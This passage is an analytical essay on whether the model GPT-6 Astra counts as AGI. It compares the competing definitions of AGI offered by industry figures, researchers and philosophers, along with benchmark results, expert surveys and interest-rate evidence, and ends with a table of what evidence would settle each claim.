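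On September 6, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, that Nvidia had put \$30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that his post promised 400,000 more chips. Huang had good reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, so his post adds little to the evidence about Astra.

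Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said of Astra, while leaving others to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He described a real AI as a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its parameters or by writing notes.

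Brockman knows OpenAI's unreleased work better than any outsider, so his opinion deserves more weight than Huang's, although he too has a product to sell. OpenAI didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter defines AGI more strictly than Brockman's description does, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflow automation, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition.

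The consultancy Forrester also answered "yes", but to a much weaker claim. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines the first of four stages as an AI that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is close to what researchers normally call narrow AI. Forrester calls this stage "competent", but the level of the same name in Google DeepMind's grid requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts accept that Astra's learning lasts only one session and that it still collaborates unreliably.

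### Creativity, data and the ten tasks

Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because it leaves open how many of his abilities Astra has. A system that had all of them would count as AGI under most definitions.

On creativity, Chen and colleagues would reply that most people never make an original discovery either. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is also hard to explain without something like creativity. But an unreleased model produced it, so the proof doesn't refute what Goertzel said about Astra.

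Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the resources that models use. He thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, read far less, and learn and reason better. The chess-master reply applies here too. Bach's standard is also higher than human level, because a machine that read as much as a person and learned equally well would fail it.

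Gary Marcus relies on a list of tasks. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven of their ten tasks are demanding but familiar kinds of work:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel
- learn the basics of a new video game within hours
- write biographies without inventing anything
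- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn ordinary written proofs into a form that software can check

The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage count success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, so a system that completed all seven familiar tasks would still need one of these three, which almost nobody achieves. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but very few well-educated adults could pass it. Forrester's complaint that the tasks resemble superintelligence is fair for those three.

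*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as writing when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The proof task looks closest to done, since Astra formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof. Success at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 is also some evidence of progress on the video-game task, though commercial games are much richer.

### Worse than almost everyone at some things

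Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, makes the most practical argument that AGI has not arrived. Todd accepts that models are superhuman at some cognitive tasks, but lists others at which they did worse than almost all people. They couldn't manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, were bad at dealing with people trying to cheat them, and struggled with Pokémon, a game that children finish.

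Some of these gaps have narrowed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Todd's complaint that models can't learn from experience over more than about a week has held up better.

People often reply that the underlying ability is already there and only needs better software around it. Todd answers that some gaps are in the ability itself, and that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has AGI yet. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support both views. Changing the surrounding software, or harness, raised Astra's score to nearly full marks with no change to the model, but somebody first had to develop the features that raised the score.

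Todd and Chen also disagree about whom to compare a model with. Todd thinks it uninteresting that a model can beat randomly chosen people, because employers hire specialists. That comparison makes sense for an employer, but no human would pass the same test. A good accountant doesn't also match the median skilled translator, surgeon and programmer. Todd's list is a stronger argument than the comparison with specialists because almost anyone can do the tasks on it.

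### Whether behaviour can settle it

Several philosophers think that no list of tasks could decide the matter. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that a definition by tasks, such as the Nature definition, can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal wouldn't distinguish it from pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data improves the imitation without producing intelligence.

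Readers of Feser's blog asked him to name a task that his argument rules out for computers. If there is none, the argument may be right about the nature of intelligence, but it doesn't limit the range of things machines can do. A calculator's answers are correct even if it understands nothing about multiplication. Brain cells also respond to physical signals, so Feser needs to explain how people grasp meaning when machines can't. He offers an explanation in a book.

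The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a more modest argument. He uses the giant lookup table to show that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and adds that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. A glance is enough to recognise an apple in a grocery store, but not if you know that somebody has been stocking the shelves with fakes. Likewise, we should interpret language models' answers using what we know about how the models are built. That seems right, and it is a reason to take studies of their internal workings seriously. Those studies found some stored answers and some general methods, so their findings don't all count against the models.

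Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that engineers already know language models work by predicting tokens, and that this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. No comparable explanation exists for people. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's test also implies that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the workings of brain cells, even though they still would be.

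### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests in response to Huang and Brockman. Besides Turing's game and the Marcus–Brundage tasks, the proposals include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from the machine's design, and the Coffee Test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

According to Diario TI, the AGI Society separated direct tests of Astra from estimates, results for earlier models, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, for example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI, which leaves open whether Astra would pass the tests it has not taken.

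Its warning against crediting one system with another's feats also applies to the Nature comment. The university's account of the comment mentions GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in a Turing test, but different models reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. This probably weakens Chen and colleagues' argument only slightly, because GPT-5 has also passed a Turing test. Still, a claim about "current models" as a group is easier to support than one about any single model.

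### Surveys and interest rates

Experts who speak up individually may not be typical, which is the main reason to survey many of them. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked about scaling up current approaches, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This result doesn't show whether they thought AGI had already arrived, and they answered before the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

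A larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the median answer as 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. A separate question about the full automation of labour produced a median date of 2116. The questions are nearly equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Because the dates depend so heavily on wording, they are poor evidence about timing, but they show that few researchers in 2023 thought such machines already existed.

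Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and about 10% of the public, seemed to know what AGI stands for. A poll that simply asked whether AGI had arrived would therefore combine answers to several different questions.

The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), because investors back their beliefs with money. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expectations of very fast growth should push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth raises rates by about one point. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but that Astra barely moved them. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average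 of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI exists, since an AI with abilities as broad as a person's might still be too slow, expensive or unreliable to transform the economy.

### What would decide each claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on levels, a battery of human abilities, and learning efficiency. It could not be decided under an economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. The table lists the definition behind each verdict above and the evidence that would decide it.

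| Claimant | Has AGI arrived? | Definition used or implied | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, by 2023 | Open-ended breadth, at any level | Success at tasks nobody trained the model for, which already exists |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | One system's results on varied tasks, including memory, compared with individual people's |
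| Huang, March 2026 | Yes | An AI that can run a company worth \$1 billion | Such a company |
| Huang, September 2026 | Yes | None given | None until he gives a definition |
| Brockman | Yes, for him | A system that learns from its user and adapts | Whether it improves at one person's work over months |
| Forrester | Yes, at the first stage | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Supervised trials that last several days |
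| Goertzel | No | Includes human creativity | Original ideas from the system itself |
| Bach | No | Better learning and reasoning than a person's, from less data | The data and computing needed for each new skill |
| Marcus | No | At least eight of the ten tasks | Judges' verdicts on the ten tasks |
| Todd | No | At least as good as skilled people at most cognitive tasks | Comparisons with skilled people, including on work that lasts weeks |
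| Feser | No | Real grasp of concepts and meaning | No behaviour could decide it |

In *Turing cycles* (2026), a post about the Nature comment, a philosophy blogger objects mainly to the question rather than the argument. The blogger argues that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that events had turned out quite differently. Disagreement over a vague boundary tends to grow near it. People may disagree at dusk about whether it is night, but not at noon. Nobody seriously argued that ELIZA or Deep Blue was AGI, so the current dispute is some evidence that AI systems have come close to the boundary, though not of which side they are on.
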